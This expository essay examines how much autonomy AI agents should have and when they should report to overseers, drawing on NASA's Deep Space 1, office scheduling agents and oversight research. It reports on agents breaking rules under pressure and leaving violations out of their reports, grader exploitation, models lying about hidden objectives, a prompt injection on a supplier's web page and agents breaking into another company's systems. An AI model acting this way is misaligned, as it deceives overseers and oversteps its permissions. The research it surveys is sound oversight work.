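In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe more than 96.5 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal takes nearly 11 minutes to travel that far and back. The round trip grew to 14 minutes when the probe was 126 million kilometres away, according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*. When a fault appeared on the controllers' screens, it was already more than five minutes old, and a command to fix it would take just as long to arrive.

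*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives two reasons for the experiment besides delay. Operators on Earth don't know the exact conditions on board, and spacecraft normally depend on a large, skilled team to write out every activity as a timed sequence of commands. Remote Agent worked from goals instead. A typical goal might be to photograph certain asteroids in the coming week and run the engine 90% of the time.

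Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule down into commands and checked that each had worked. A diagnostic program called Livingstone compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware to identify which component had failed and suggest a repair. If no repair would let the schedule continue, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new schedule from the planner.

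The engineers also limited Remote Agent to controlling the ion engine, camera, navigation, attitude and a few power switches. All its messages to the other flight software went through a separate program that could cut it off. Either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. Signals took 11 minutes to make the round trip, so the onboard protection mattered more in an emergency. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in convincing the mission's managers that they could easily take the spacecraft back.

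The test began on Monday 17 May and caused some worry almost immediately. Data from the planner showed it searching for a plan by a different route than in a ground test the day before. The plan was correct, and the team later found that the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground. Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, by making a new plan that left the camera on. It also turned the spacecraft towards its target asteroids and photographed them while no communication was possible.

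At about 7:00 the next morning, California time, the team realised that Remote Agent had failed to turn off the ion engine. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The controllers used low-level commands to gather more information and then stopped the experiment. It had met about 70% of its objectives by then.

Two processes in the executive had deadlocked in flight, each waiting for a signal from the other. The fault depended on split-second timing, which made it almost impossible to catch by ordinary testing, and more than 300 hours of testing the whole system never triggered it. In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the code, as *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes. They used a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of the software.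 In the error they found, a process checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, missing any event that occurred between the check and the sleep.

The team on the ground identified the cause by late that afternoon, largely because Remote Agent reported so much. It sent a message for every significant event, including the messages its parts sent one another, along with regular signals that it was still running. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, explains that this let the team see straight away that the program was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. They could also rule out a cancelled plan or a single unsent command. But many reports made sense only alongside earlier ones, and one display gave false information about the plan because it couldn't handle missing messages.

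The engineers wrote a correction overnight, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. Instead, they allowed a new six-hour test with the old software on Friday 21 May. A message about the engine was lost on board, so Remote Agent had incorrect information about the engine's state. This turned out to be harmless, and the test met the remaining objectives.

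The experiment is good evidence that an agent can work from goals without approval for each step. But the test lasted only a few days and the team monitored it around the clock, so it does not show that people can stop watching. The team also had time to respond, because an engine running some hours longer than planned is a far milder fault than one that destroys a spacecraft in ten minutes.

Mars missions now routinely divide the work in a similar way. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, can find its own way around rocks, while people on Earth choose where it should go and mark areas it must avoid.

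### Rare disasters

The main objection to Dessein's comparison is that a squared loss leaves out catastrophes. In the example of the arm, the worst possible error produces a loss of 1, and no outcome produces a loss of 100 or 1,000.

A heavier penalty for large errors wouldn't necessarily hurt the case for delegation. With b = 0.1, the vehicle is never off by more than 0.1, whereas a crew that hears "high" and uses 0.65 can be off by as much as 0.35. The case is weaker when a small error in one direction is disastrous. If any pull that is 0.1 or more too strong breaks the bolt, the vehicle breaks it every time, while the crew, with much cruder information, breaks it only 30% of the time.

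The bias may also be small on nearly all occasions and enormous on a few. With b = 0.1, letting the vehicle decide reduces the crew's loss by about 0.021 per decision on average. One disaster in 4,800 decisions would cancel that advantage, if it caused a loss of 100 that the crew would have prevented by keeping the decision. A trial of a few hundred decisions could easily contain no disaster, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that delegation was safe.

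Supporters of independence can reply that this is what the limits are for. The overseer can forbid or require approval for the few actions that might cause a disaster, and leave the agent free to do everything else. That brings them close to Shavit and colleagues, who would also require approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The remaining disagreement is about cases that no rule covers, where supporters of approval want the agent to stop and supporters of independence want it to carry on.

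The reply works only for disasters the overseer has thought of. Bernard and colleagues admit that they had no method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, which made it difficult to say exactly where its safe limits were. In some cases they added rules to keep the spacecraft out of situations they hadn't tested. Engineers can do that for a two-day test with a fixed list of activities, but it is much harder for an agent that works on the open internet.

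### Limits for AI agents

An overseer can limit either what an AI agent is able to do or how far it may act without the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes the two by describing an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which could run unsupervised all day, and an agent with many powerful tools that is designed to ask for feedback. Developers can therefore give a very capable agent little independence, or a weak one a great deal. The case for independence within preset limits is easy to make for the calculator agent, because its tools limit the damage whatever it decides. Most useful agents need tools that can do harm, so their limits have to cover how they use those tools.

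Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If the leader approved every message, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. If she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally, she could miss a single email that revealed unpublished work to a journalist.

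One proposal is for the human supervisor to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda contains rules, constraints and values, along with escalation conditions that state when the agent must hand a matter over to the supervisor. Afterwards, the supervisor inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round. The proposal is meant to add to live oversight, since the escalation conditions determine when the supervisor steps in.

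The agenda has to spell out much that a human assistant would already understand. A new secretary learns from colleagues why some correspondents need careful handling, and the group leader can ask whether the secretary sees the point of a rule. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has not learned a profession in this way, and that talking to it is not guaranteed to change how it behaves. An agent can also get every immediate decision right and still miss the larger purpose, as in an example they borrow of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but does not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Mission command is therefore a poor guide to AI agents, because it relies on officers using years of shared training to fill in what a short order leaves out.

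The plan can fail in four places, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The group leader might forget to mention unpublished work, or the software might turn her rule into a filter that checks messages but not attachments. The agent might break a rule it had received correctly, or the leader might overlook the breach when she reads the logs. Better limits would help with the first two failures, but the last two depend on monitoring and on someone having time to read the logs.

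They hold the group leader answerable for whatever goes wrong, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions before the agent began. That gives her a strong reason to write the agenda carefully, but it doesn't let her recall an email the agent has already sent.

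## The case for reporting only when it matters

The escalation conditions in the group leader's agenda state when her agent must hand a matter over to her. Some engineers and researchers would run nearly all of an agent's communication that way. They think an agent should be silent by default and send a report only when it is worth the time and attention it takes. Someone has to read every message, including those that change nothing, and a reader who has skimmed a hundred routine messages may well skim the one that needed an answer.

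Either the overseer sets a trigger for reports in advance, such as a temperature limit, or the agent judges in each case whether to report. A fixed trigger is easy to predict and check. An agent's judgement can allow for circumstances that nobody listed, but it makes the agent's silence harder to interpret.

### Four tones from Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1, the probe on which NASA tested Remote Agent, also carried an experiment in reporting by exception. Controllers traditionally contacted a deep-space mission daily or several times a week to download data on its condition. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations* that engineers spent a lot of time analysing this data, which mostly showed nothing wrong. The downloads also took up time on NASA's few large antennas for deep-space communication, which could not have served all the missions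 planned for the following few years.

Under the new system, called beacon monitoring, software on board assessed the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four radio tones.

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and nobody needs to download data. |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not pressing has happened, such as a device resetting itself. Make contact when convenient. |
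| Important | The spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data, for example because its memory is nearly full. Make contact within a certain time. |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone. Intervene immediately. |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna is not pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission. |

The spacecraft sent its tone for 30 to 60 minutes a day, at a scheduled time, because transmitting used power that the ion engine needed. A choice of four tones carries only two bits, but because the tone is scheduled, controllers also learn something when it doesn't arrive. If a healthy spacecraft never transmitted, they could not tell it from one that had failed.

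In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues warn against thinking of the tone as a small amount of data, because it then becomes easy to argue for slightly more. They compare it to a command that the spacecraft sends to the ground. If the command is to make contact, the spacecraft follows up with a summary. The onboard software keeps detailed readings from the sensors involved in each unusual event, and only sparse snapshots of everything else, so the summary fits into one session of four to eight hours.

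The beacon's designers expected it to make the mission safer, even though it meant less reporting. Deep Space 1 was moving towards one full data session a week. If a fault shut down the ion engine just after a session, the controllers might not find out for a week, and losing more than a few weeks of thrust would make the spacecraft miss its target asteroid. A tone between sessions could cut the delay to a few days or less. That improvement is relative to weekly contact, which was a result of tight budgets. Daily downloads would have revealed a stopped engine just as quickly.

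The beacon's triggers were its weak part. When engineers redesigned the flight software about 18 months before launch, they separated the beacon from the spacecraft's fault protection, which combined several readings to identify a fault. Fault protection still triggered the urgent tone whenever it put the spacecraft into standby, but the two middle tones now depended on simple upper and lower limits for individual sensors. Sherwood and colleagues call this method much less sophisticated and recommend that future missions fully integrate the beacon with fault protection.

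The team also found that taking navigation pictures changed the transmitter's temperature, which could make its frequency drift too far for the detector to pick up a weak tone. They proposed waiting about four hours for the temperature to settle. Otherwise the controllers might have missed a "nominal" tone and searched for a fault that didn't exist.

Engineers also need to revise the triggers during a mission. A device reset might deserve the urgent tone early on, when nobody understands its consequences, and only the "interesting" tone a few months later. Sherwood and colleagues listed which events set off which tones in a table that the team could easily change. They also planned to test limits that a neural network had learned from normal readings, though fault protection would keep its fixed limits. The flight test succeeded, according to DeCoste and colleagues, and the team began adopting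 the beacon for the extended mission to save money.

### Event-triggered control

Control engineers use a general version of the fixed trigger, called *event-triggered control*. The sensor measures continuously but transmits only when the error passes a threshold, and the controller corrects the error then.

Suppose a current pushes the hovering undersea vehicle 10 centimetres to the left or right every minute, with equal probability. The vehicle reports when it is a metre from its spot, and the crew immediately steers it back. This happens every 100 minutes on average. If the vehicle instead reported exactly every 100 minutes, the crew would use the link just as much but hold the vehicle less accurately. The average squared distance from the spot would be about 0.5 square metres, compared with 0.17 when the vehicle reports at one metre. In over a quarter of the fixed intervals, the vehicle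 would end up more than a metre away.

The trigger does better because it sends reports when they are useful. On a fixed schedule, some reports arrive when the vehicle happens to be near its spot, and others arrive long after it has wandered off. A higher threshold means fewer reports but less accuracy. In this example, doubling it to two metres would mean a quarter as many reports and about four times the average squared error.

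The crew can take silence to mean that the vehicle is within a metre of where it should be only if every report arrives. If a report is lost, the vehicle keeps drifting while the crew believes it is in place. A crew that expects a report at noon knows by one minute past that something is wrong. A sensible design therefore repeats a triggered report until someone acknowledges it, and adds an occasional routine signal like the beacon's nominal tone. One storm can also trigger reports from many vehicles at once, so an overseer who is idle most of the day may receive a surge of requests.

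### Agents that ask, wait and take the decision back

A fixed trigger determines when an agent reports, but not what it does if nobody answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in software office assistants used at the University of Southern California in 2000. An agent with *adjustable autonomy* changes how much it decides alone as the situation changes. Each member of a research group had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday often didn't know whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but wouldn't want to be asked every few minutes.

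The first version of Friday learned from users' past answers when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday would act alone. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to choose. Another generalised too far from its training examples, cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

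Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday needed a *strategy*, a planned sequence of steps, rather than a single choice between asking and acting. It might ask the user, wait five minutes and then decide alone. Or it might postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and make the decision itself only if there was still no answer. The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to reply by a given time, how the delay would affect everyone else, and how disruptive it would be to rearrange the meeting.

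A simplified calculation shows when Friday should stop waiting for the user. Suppose the user's decision would be worth 4 points more than Friday's. A user at a desk replied after five minutes on average, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is roughly 20%, and waiting one more minute gains about 0.8 points on average. A user with a handheld device took an hour on average, so the gain falls to about 0.07 points. Friday should keep waiting as long as the harm to the other participants from another minute's delay is smaller than the gain. If that harm keeps rising as people arrive and sit down, Friday should eventually take the decision back. If it stays low and constant, and the chance of a reply doesn't change, Friday should wait until the user replies.

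Extra time helps most when a user's reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Another 15 minutes won't help if the user is about to answer anyway or has switched off the phone. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no particular number of postponements is best in general. For Friday, they penalized each further postponement of a meeting more heavily and ruled out a fourth.

They estimated the value of several strategies for a small meeting in which the user, who was in the office, had an active role. Acting alone scored 14.8, asking and then taking the decision back scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting where the user only had to listen and was away from the department, asking first scored no better than acting alone. These scores rest on the developers' rough estimates of costs and response times, but the differences are large enough to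 explain why a single rule had failed so badly.

The new version looked ahead at possible replies and delays and chose the strategy with the best expected result. Users could overrule it in advance, for example by forbidding it to move meetings to lunchtime. Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users about half the meetings moved, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. None of the earlier disasters recurred, and the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. The trial had only about ten users, all from the group that built the system, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

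Scerri and colleagues then varied the costs and counted the situations in which the computed strategy was to ask. The count rose to a peak at middle costs and then fell, although one might expect it to fall steadily as the cost of delay rises.

When rescheduling causes little disruption, a mistake does little harm, so Friday decides without asking. When rescheduling is very disruptive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't reschedule, so again it doesn't need to ask. The user's knowledge is most useful between these extremes, where the right choice is unclear, much as asking is most valuable in the off-switch game when the robot is undecided.

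The same peak appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping other people waiting. The high end is less reassuring here, because Friday acts alone to avoid the harm of waiting for a reply, even though its own decision may be poor. An overseer who sees an agent acting independently in an emergency where delay is very harmful should therefore not assume that the agent is sure of its decision. The peak comes from counting cases in the computed strategies, and the field trial didn't test whether people's agents behaved this way.

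### How many actions should a person review?

An agent that takes thousands of similar actions raises a simpler question, which is what share of them a person should look at. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a small model of the trade-off. Let a be the share of actions that go ahead without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the harm to expect from an unreviewed one. Errors can also spread, because an agent builds on its earlier unreviewed work, and β measures how strongly. The expected cost per action is

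T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm. Raising a slightly saves c in reviewing and adds h(1 + 2βa) in harm, so the total is lowest where those two are equal:

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

If the formula gives less than 0, a person should review everything. If it gives more than 1, which happens when h is below c/(1 + 2β), nobody needs to review anything. The next table uses β = 1.5 and expresses costs as multiples of the cost of one review.

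| Harm relative to review cost (h/c) | Best share without review | Cost at the best share | Cost if a person reviews everything | Cost if nobody reviews anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |

Darapaneni and colleagues give 0.78 and 0.08 as the best shares for a low-stakes and a medium-stakes agent. They describe the low-stakes harm as a third of the review cost, but 0.78 is the best share when the ratio of harm to review cost is 0.3, and an exact third gives 0.67. The difference matters little, since the total cost hardly changes near the best share. Dropping review raises the total cost only about 3% above the optimum at a ratio of 0.3, but doubles it at a ratio of 0.8, so an overseer unsure of the stakes has good reason to err toward more review.

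The model is an illustration, and Darapaneni and colleagues state that nobody has estimated its inputs. They call for measuring the harm per unreviewed action and how far errors spread in a real deployment. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

More importantly for this view, it treats all actions as alike. Suppose h/c is 0.8 and a tenth of the actions cause all the harm. An agent that sent exactly those for review would reduce the cost from 0.99 to 0.10. Most of the promise of reporting by exception therefore depends on how well the agent can pick out the harmful actions.

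### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study whether an agent and its overseer can learn this selection together. They leave a finished agent unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the human decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*, without seeing the layer's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
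|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead. | The action goes ahead. |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead. | The human can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down. |

The human can change the outcome in only one of the four cases, so the arrangement is safe only if the agent asks when it should. The main theorem gives a condition under which the agent's preference for acting alone does not harm the human.

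The theorem requires the agent and the human to be in a *potential game*. In such a game, when either player changes only their own behaviour, a shared quantity, Φ, rises or falls by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. Each player's total value is Φ plus a part that depends only on the other player's behaviour.

If the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and doesn't lose by it, Φ cannot have fallen, because the part of the agent's value that depends on the human hasn't changed. The human's value changes by the same amount as Φ, plus any change in the human's separate part. Overman and Bayati assume that this separate part never falls when the agent stops asking, in which case the human cannot lose either. The assumption would fail for an overseer who benefits from the questions themselves, perhaps because they keep her familiar with the work.

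The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever helps one helps the other by definition. The hard part becomes designing a reward that penalises every unsafe action by the right amount. Small private interests can also add up. If each player's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the bound on the human's loss is 400κ.

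The first test used a grid of 10 by 12 squares. The agent learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava across it in three places. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human didn't know the way and, when overseeing, only picked a random move that avoided the lava. The rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rates of asking and overseeing each fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The agent still asked often, but the test shows that an overseer who can recognise danger may be useful even without knowing how to do the task.

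The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. The researchers trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

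Those figures are close to the ideal of silence except when it matters, but the test conditions were favourable. A language model played the human, so the overseer was never tired or away, and Overman and Bayati leave trials with real overseers to future work. The scenarios also came with risky steps already labelled and penalties attached, which gave the agent many clear examples of when to ask, but nobody has made those labels for a new job.

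Overman and Bayati do not let the human intervene unless asked, because they want to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring and have in mind work where forcing an intervention would be too expensive or impossible. A real overseer would often also have an off switch. Without one, the human loses the last chance to correct the agent if it fails to ask even once.

### How many questions are enough?

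Training by trial and error has a drawback when some errors are irreparable, because the agent has to make an error to learn from it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that can ask a mentor questions instead. They prove that, in general, either the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of decisions, or catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run.

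Suppose the undersea vehicle faces 1,000 pipes that have nothing in common, and pulling one without asking carries a 1% risk of disaster. If it asks about half of them, its chance of pulling the other 500 without a disaster is less than 1%. The vehicle therefore can't safely skip half the questions, because even a small risk becomes a near certainty when it is repeated hundreds of times.

The prospects are much better if answers carry over between cases. If the 1,000 pipes come in only 20 kinds, and one answer settles each kind, the vehicle needs to ask only 20 questions, covering 2% of its decisions. Plaut and his co-authors prove a general version of this. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary standards, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, then the share of decisions it has to ask about shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the extra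 risk compared with having the mentor decide. An agent should therefore ask often at first and rarely once it has experience, which is roughly how people train apprentices. But it has to recognise when a pipe is of a new kind.

### Errors the agent doesn't notice

The most serious objection to letting agents choose their own reports is that an agent unaware of its mistake never reports it. Several of the cases above show this. The Friday that cancelled the director's meeting had generalised wrongly from its training examples and had no sign that anything was wrong. A vehicle that mistakes a new kind of pipe for a familiar one will not ask about it.

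Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reorders supplies for a factory. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within its spending limit, and as far as the agent can tell, it has bought from the only supplier available. Better judgement about when to ask wouldn't help, because the text that corrupted the decision also removed the agent's reason to doubt it.

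Supporters of reporting by exception can answer that the trigger needn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work. A separate program could compare each price with the market, or alert someone when one supplier wins ten orders in a row. It could also send an alert when an expected event is overdue, which could catch failures the agent doesn't recognize. Controllers noticed Remote Agent's deadlock, for example, because the ion engine hadn't switched off. These triggers are a form of monitoring, and they find only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for.

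Random checks don't have that limitation. Suppose a person at the factory inspects a random 5% of orders, whether or not the agent sees a problem, and recognises an inflated price. The chance of catching the fault at least once in forty orders is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Inspecting 10% of orders raises it to over 98%. The checks also show how often the agent is wrong when it reports nothing. The review-cost model lacks that figure, and the agent's own reports can never supply it.

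Spot checks work here because the purchasing agent repeats its mistake. If the mistake happens only once, checking 5% of actions misses it nineteen times out of twenty, and even a check that catches it may come after the damage. For a single irreversible action, such as breaking the bolt on a live pipe, the overseer still needs to require approval, however sure the agent is.

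## The case for making reports cheap and safe to send

Some economists and AI researchers study what an agent loses by meeting an overseer's demands, such as approval rules, spot checks and alarm thresholds. An agent that loses something whenever it asks a question or admits a mistake will tend to communicate less, whatever the rules require, and it may leave out the reports the overseer most needs. The undersea vehicle, for example, may lose much more by reporting a broken bolt than by reporting a quiet hour on the seabed.

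Reporting can harm a program in a narrower sense than it can harm an employee, by lowering its score or the value it calculates for an option. Developers score a model's behaviour during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If stopping to ask lowered the score, the finished model will probably ask less, even when nobody is scoring it. Other programs calculate the value of each option as they work, and their designers can subtract a penalty for every message.

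### How designers discourage communication

The simplest method is to penalize the agent equally for every message, perhaps to save the vehicle's battery. The agent then drops the messages it values least, which is what the designers want as long as it can tell which messages matter.

A penalty for interrupting the work particularly discourages an agent from reporting that it can't finish without breaking a rule. Designers create such a penalty when they reward only finished jobs, and they can create similar pressure by telling the agent to keep going. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested the effect of that instruction on 12 AI models. They wrote 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a second signature. Nobody was available to give permission, so to follow the rules the agent had to stop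 and report back. In some runs, the researchers told the agent not to stop until the work was done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

The pressure raised the average rate of violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Half of the added violations came before the agent had been sent back even once, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. In a sample of violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 89% of cases, and the final reports often left the violation out. Rates under pressure varied widely between models, with one breaking document rules in 1% of runs and another in almost 90%.

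Punishing an agent for bad news is worse for the overseer than penalising it for every message, because the agent learns to withhold alarming reports and send only reassuring ones. An overseer who receives only good news may not realise that anything is missing.

Training for speed can make agents' messages unreadable to people even if nobody penalises communication. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, lists messages between agents that drift "beyond human legibility" among the failures that worry safety researchers. Agents rewarded only for quick results have no reason to write one another messages a person can follow, and full sentences take longer. The overseer might then receive every message without understanding any of them. Keeping the messages readable may mean accepting a slower or less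 capable system.

### What a higher cost of asking does to deferral

In the off-switch game, a robot never loses by consulting a rational human. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that this holds only if the human's answers take no time or effort. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a robot and a human share a goal that only the human knows. In practice the human has to listen and think while the robot waits, at every step of a long job. Asking every time will rarely be the best plan, so the robot will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it.

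Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as a disaster. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, and one that asks less often still values the answers and switches off when told to. But they show that the burden of answering questions is hard to avoid, because people make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. The robot should therefore ask about small, simple steps, which means asking many more questions.

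In the rusted nut example, the more confident vehicle is the first to stop asking as the penalty for asking rises. Asking was worth 2 to a vehicle that put the chance of a dead pipe at 90%, and 5 to one that put it at 50%. With a penalty of 3, the vehicle at 50% still asks, but the one at 90% pulls without asking, and one time in ten the pipe is live.

The confident vehicle is right not to ask if an answer really uses up crew time worth 3. But suppose the crew's time is worth only 1, and the designers set the penalty for asking at 3 to stop the vehicle bothering people. Each question it then fails to ask at 90% confidence leaves the crew worse off by 1 on average. Designers who want an agent to ask the right questions should set the penalty equal to the value of the time an answer really takes.

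The replies available to the human matter too. Freedman and Gleave imagine a job of 100 rounds and a robot with two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the −1 action. If the human can say only "go ahead" or "switch off", a refusal would end the job with 99 rounds left, so the robot does better by ignoring the instruction and proposing the other action. A third reply, "wait", solves the problem by letting the human turn down one proposal without ending the job.

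### When an agent reports its own mistake

An agent that has already made a mistake faces a different choice. Suppose the vehicle has cracked a flange. Let p be the chance that the crew discovers the crack without being told, F the penalty if they do, and r the penalty if the vehicle reports it. Silence costs the vehicle p × F on average, so it reports only if

r < p × F.

Suppose an agent minimizes its expected penalty. If a hidden mistake has a 0.2 chance of discovery and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for silence is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent reports the mistake only if the penalty for reporting is less than 2. An overseer who applies the full penalty of 10 even when the agent reports its own mistake therefore rewards silence. Under that rule the agent would never report, whatever the chance of discovery, because the expected penalty for silence is at most the full penalty.

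The overseer can meet the condition by lowering r or raising p. If better inspection doubled the chance of discovery to 0.4, the vehicle would report whenever r was below 4. Monitoring and lenient treatment of reports therefore work well together. A charge per message offsets the benefit of both because it increases r.

The condition applies only to an agent that has detected its own mistake. It also assumes that the agent weighs the penalties and roughly estimates the chance of discovery. A trained model may do neither and simply repeat behavior that earned high scores in training.

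### What happens with people

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines why employees hold back their real opinions in firms that rely on a supervisor's judgement to decide how well someone has worked. If the supervisor judges a report partly by whether it matches her own impression, a worker who can guess that impression has a reason to shift the report towards it. She may then mistake her own opinion for independent confirmation. The firm needs some way to reward effort, and in Prendergast's model that reward, rather than vanity, creates the pressure to agree. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers report honestly.

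The conflict between effort and honesty may be avoidable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can secure both in Prendergast's setting. This result and Prendergast's are both theoretical, and together they suggest that the form of the reward matters more than whether there is one.

In American aviation, for example, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the regulator may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate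 violations, crimes or accidents, and it doesn't apply if the regulator has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

These terms make r small for an honest slip and keep the full penalty for deliberate misconduct. They also separate the organisation that receives the reports from the one that punishes. The system shows that limited immunity can work on a national scale. It is weaker evidence of how much the immunity helps, because we can't tell from a count of voluntary reports how many errors people still don't report, or how many they would have reported anyway.

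### Training models to confess

Another reason for developers to be careful about punishing AI models is that penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) notes this risk in earlier research on monitoring.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty for honesty altogether. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. In the self-report condition, r is zero or less because an honest admission earns more reward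 than a false denial.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't manage this, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of violations it failed to confess to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, and almost half if it misbehaved in only 10%. Given the design of the tasks, the first is probably nearer the truth, but the share can't be worked out from the 4.4% alone.

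In a second, more informative experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader, which the model could fool, for both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI argues that this happened because a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. Most of the remaining failures came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

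OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data. A much smaller replication on the blog abhishuoza also found that training made confessions more honest. They stayed honest under most instructions to be dishonest, but not under an explicit jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's training). As in OpenAI's study, honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work.

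Other researchers train models to reveal hidden aims. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned models that had a hidden objective and used an F1 score to measure how well the answers revealed it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Models trained to report on themselves scored 0.98, while a model without this training lied when questioned and scored 0. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* extends the idea to agents that signal misbehavior as it happens, so the overseer need not wait for a confession.

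### A channel for raising concerns

A company that rents someone else's model can't always retrain it. Gomez tested a cheaper option, giving the agent a tool to report problems with its task.

Agents need an easy and safe way to report problems. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were given tasks that were impossible as set up. They looked for ways around the problem instead of reporting it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review named difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of the causes.

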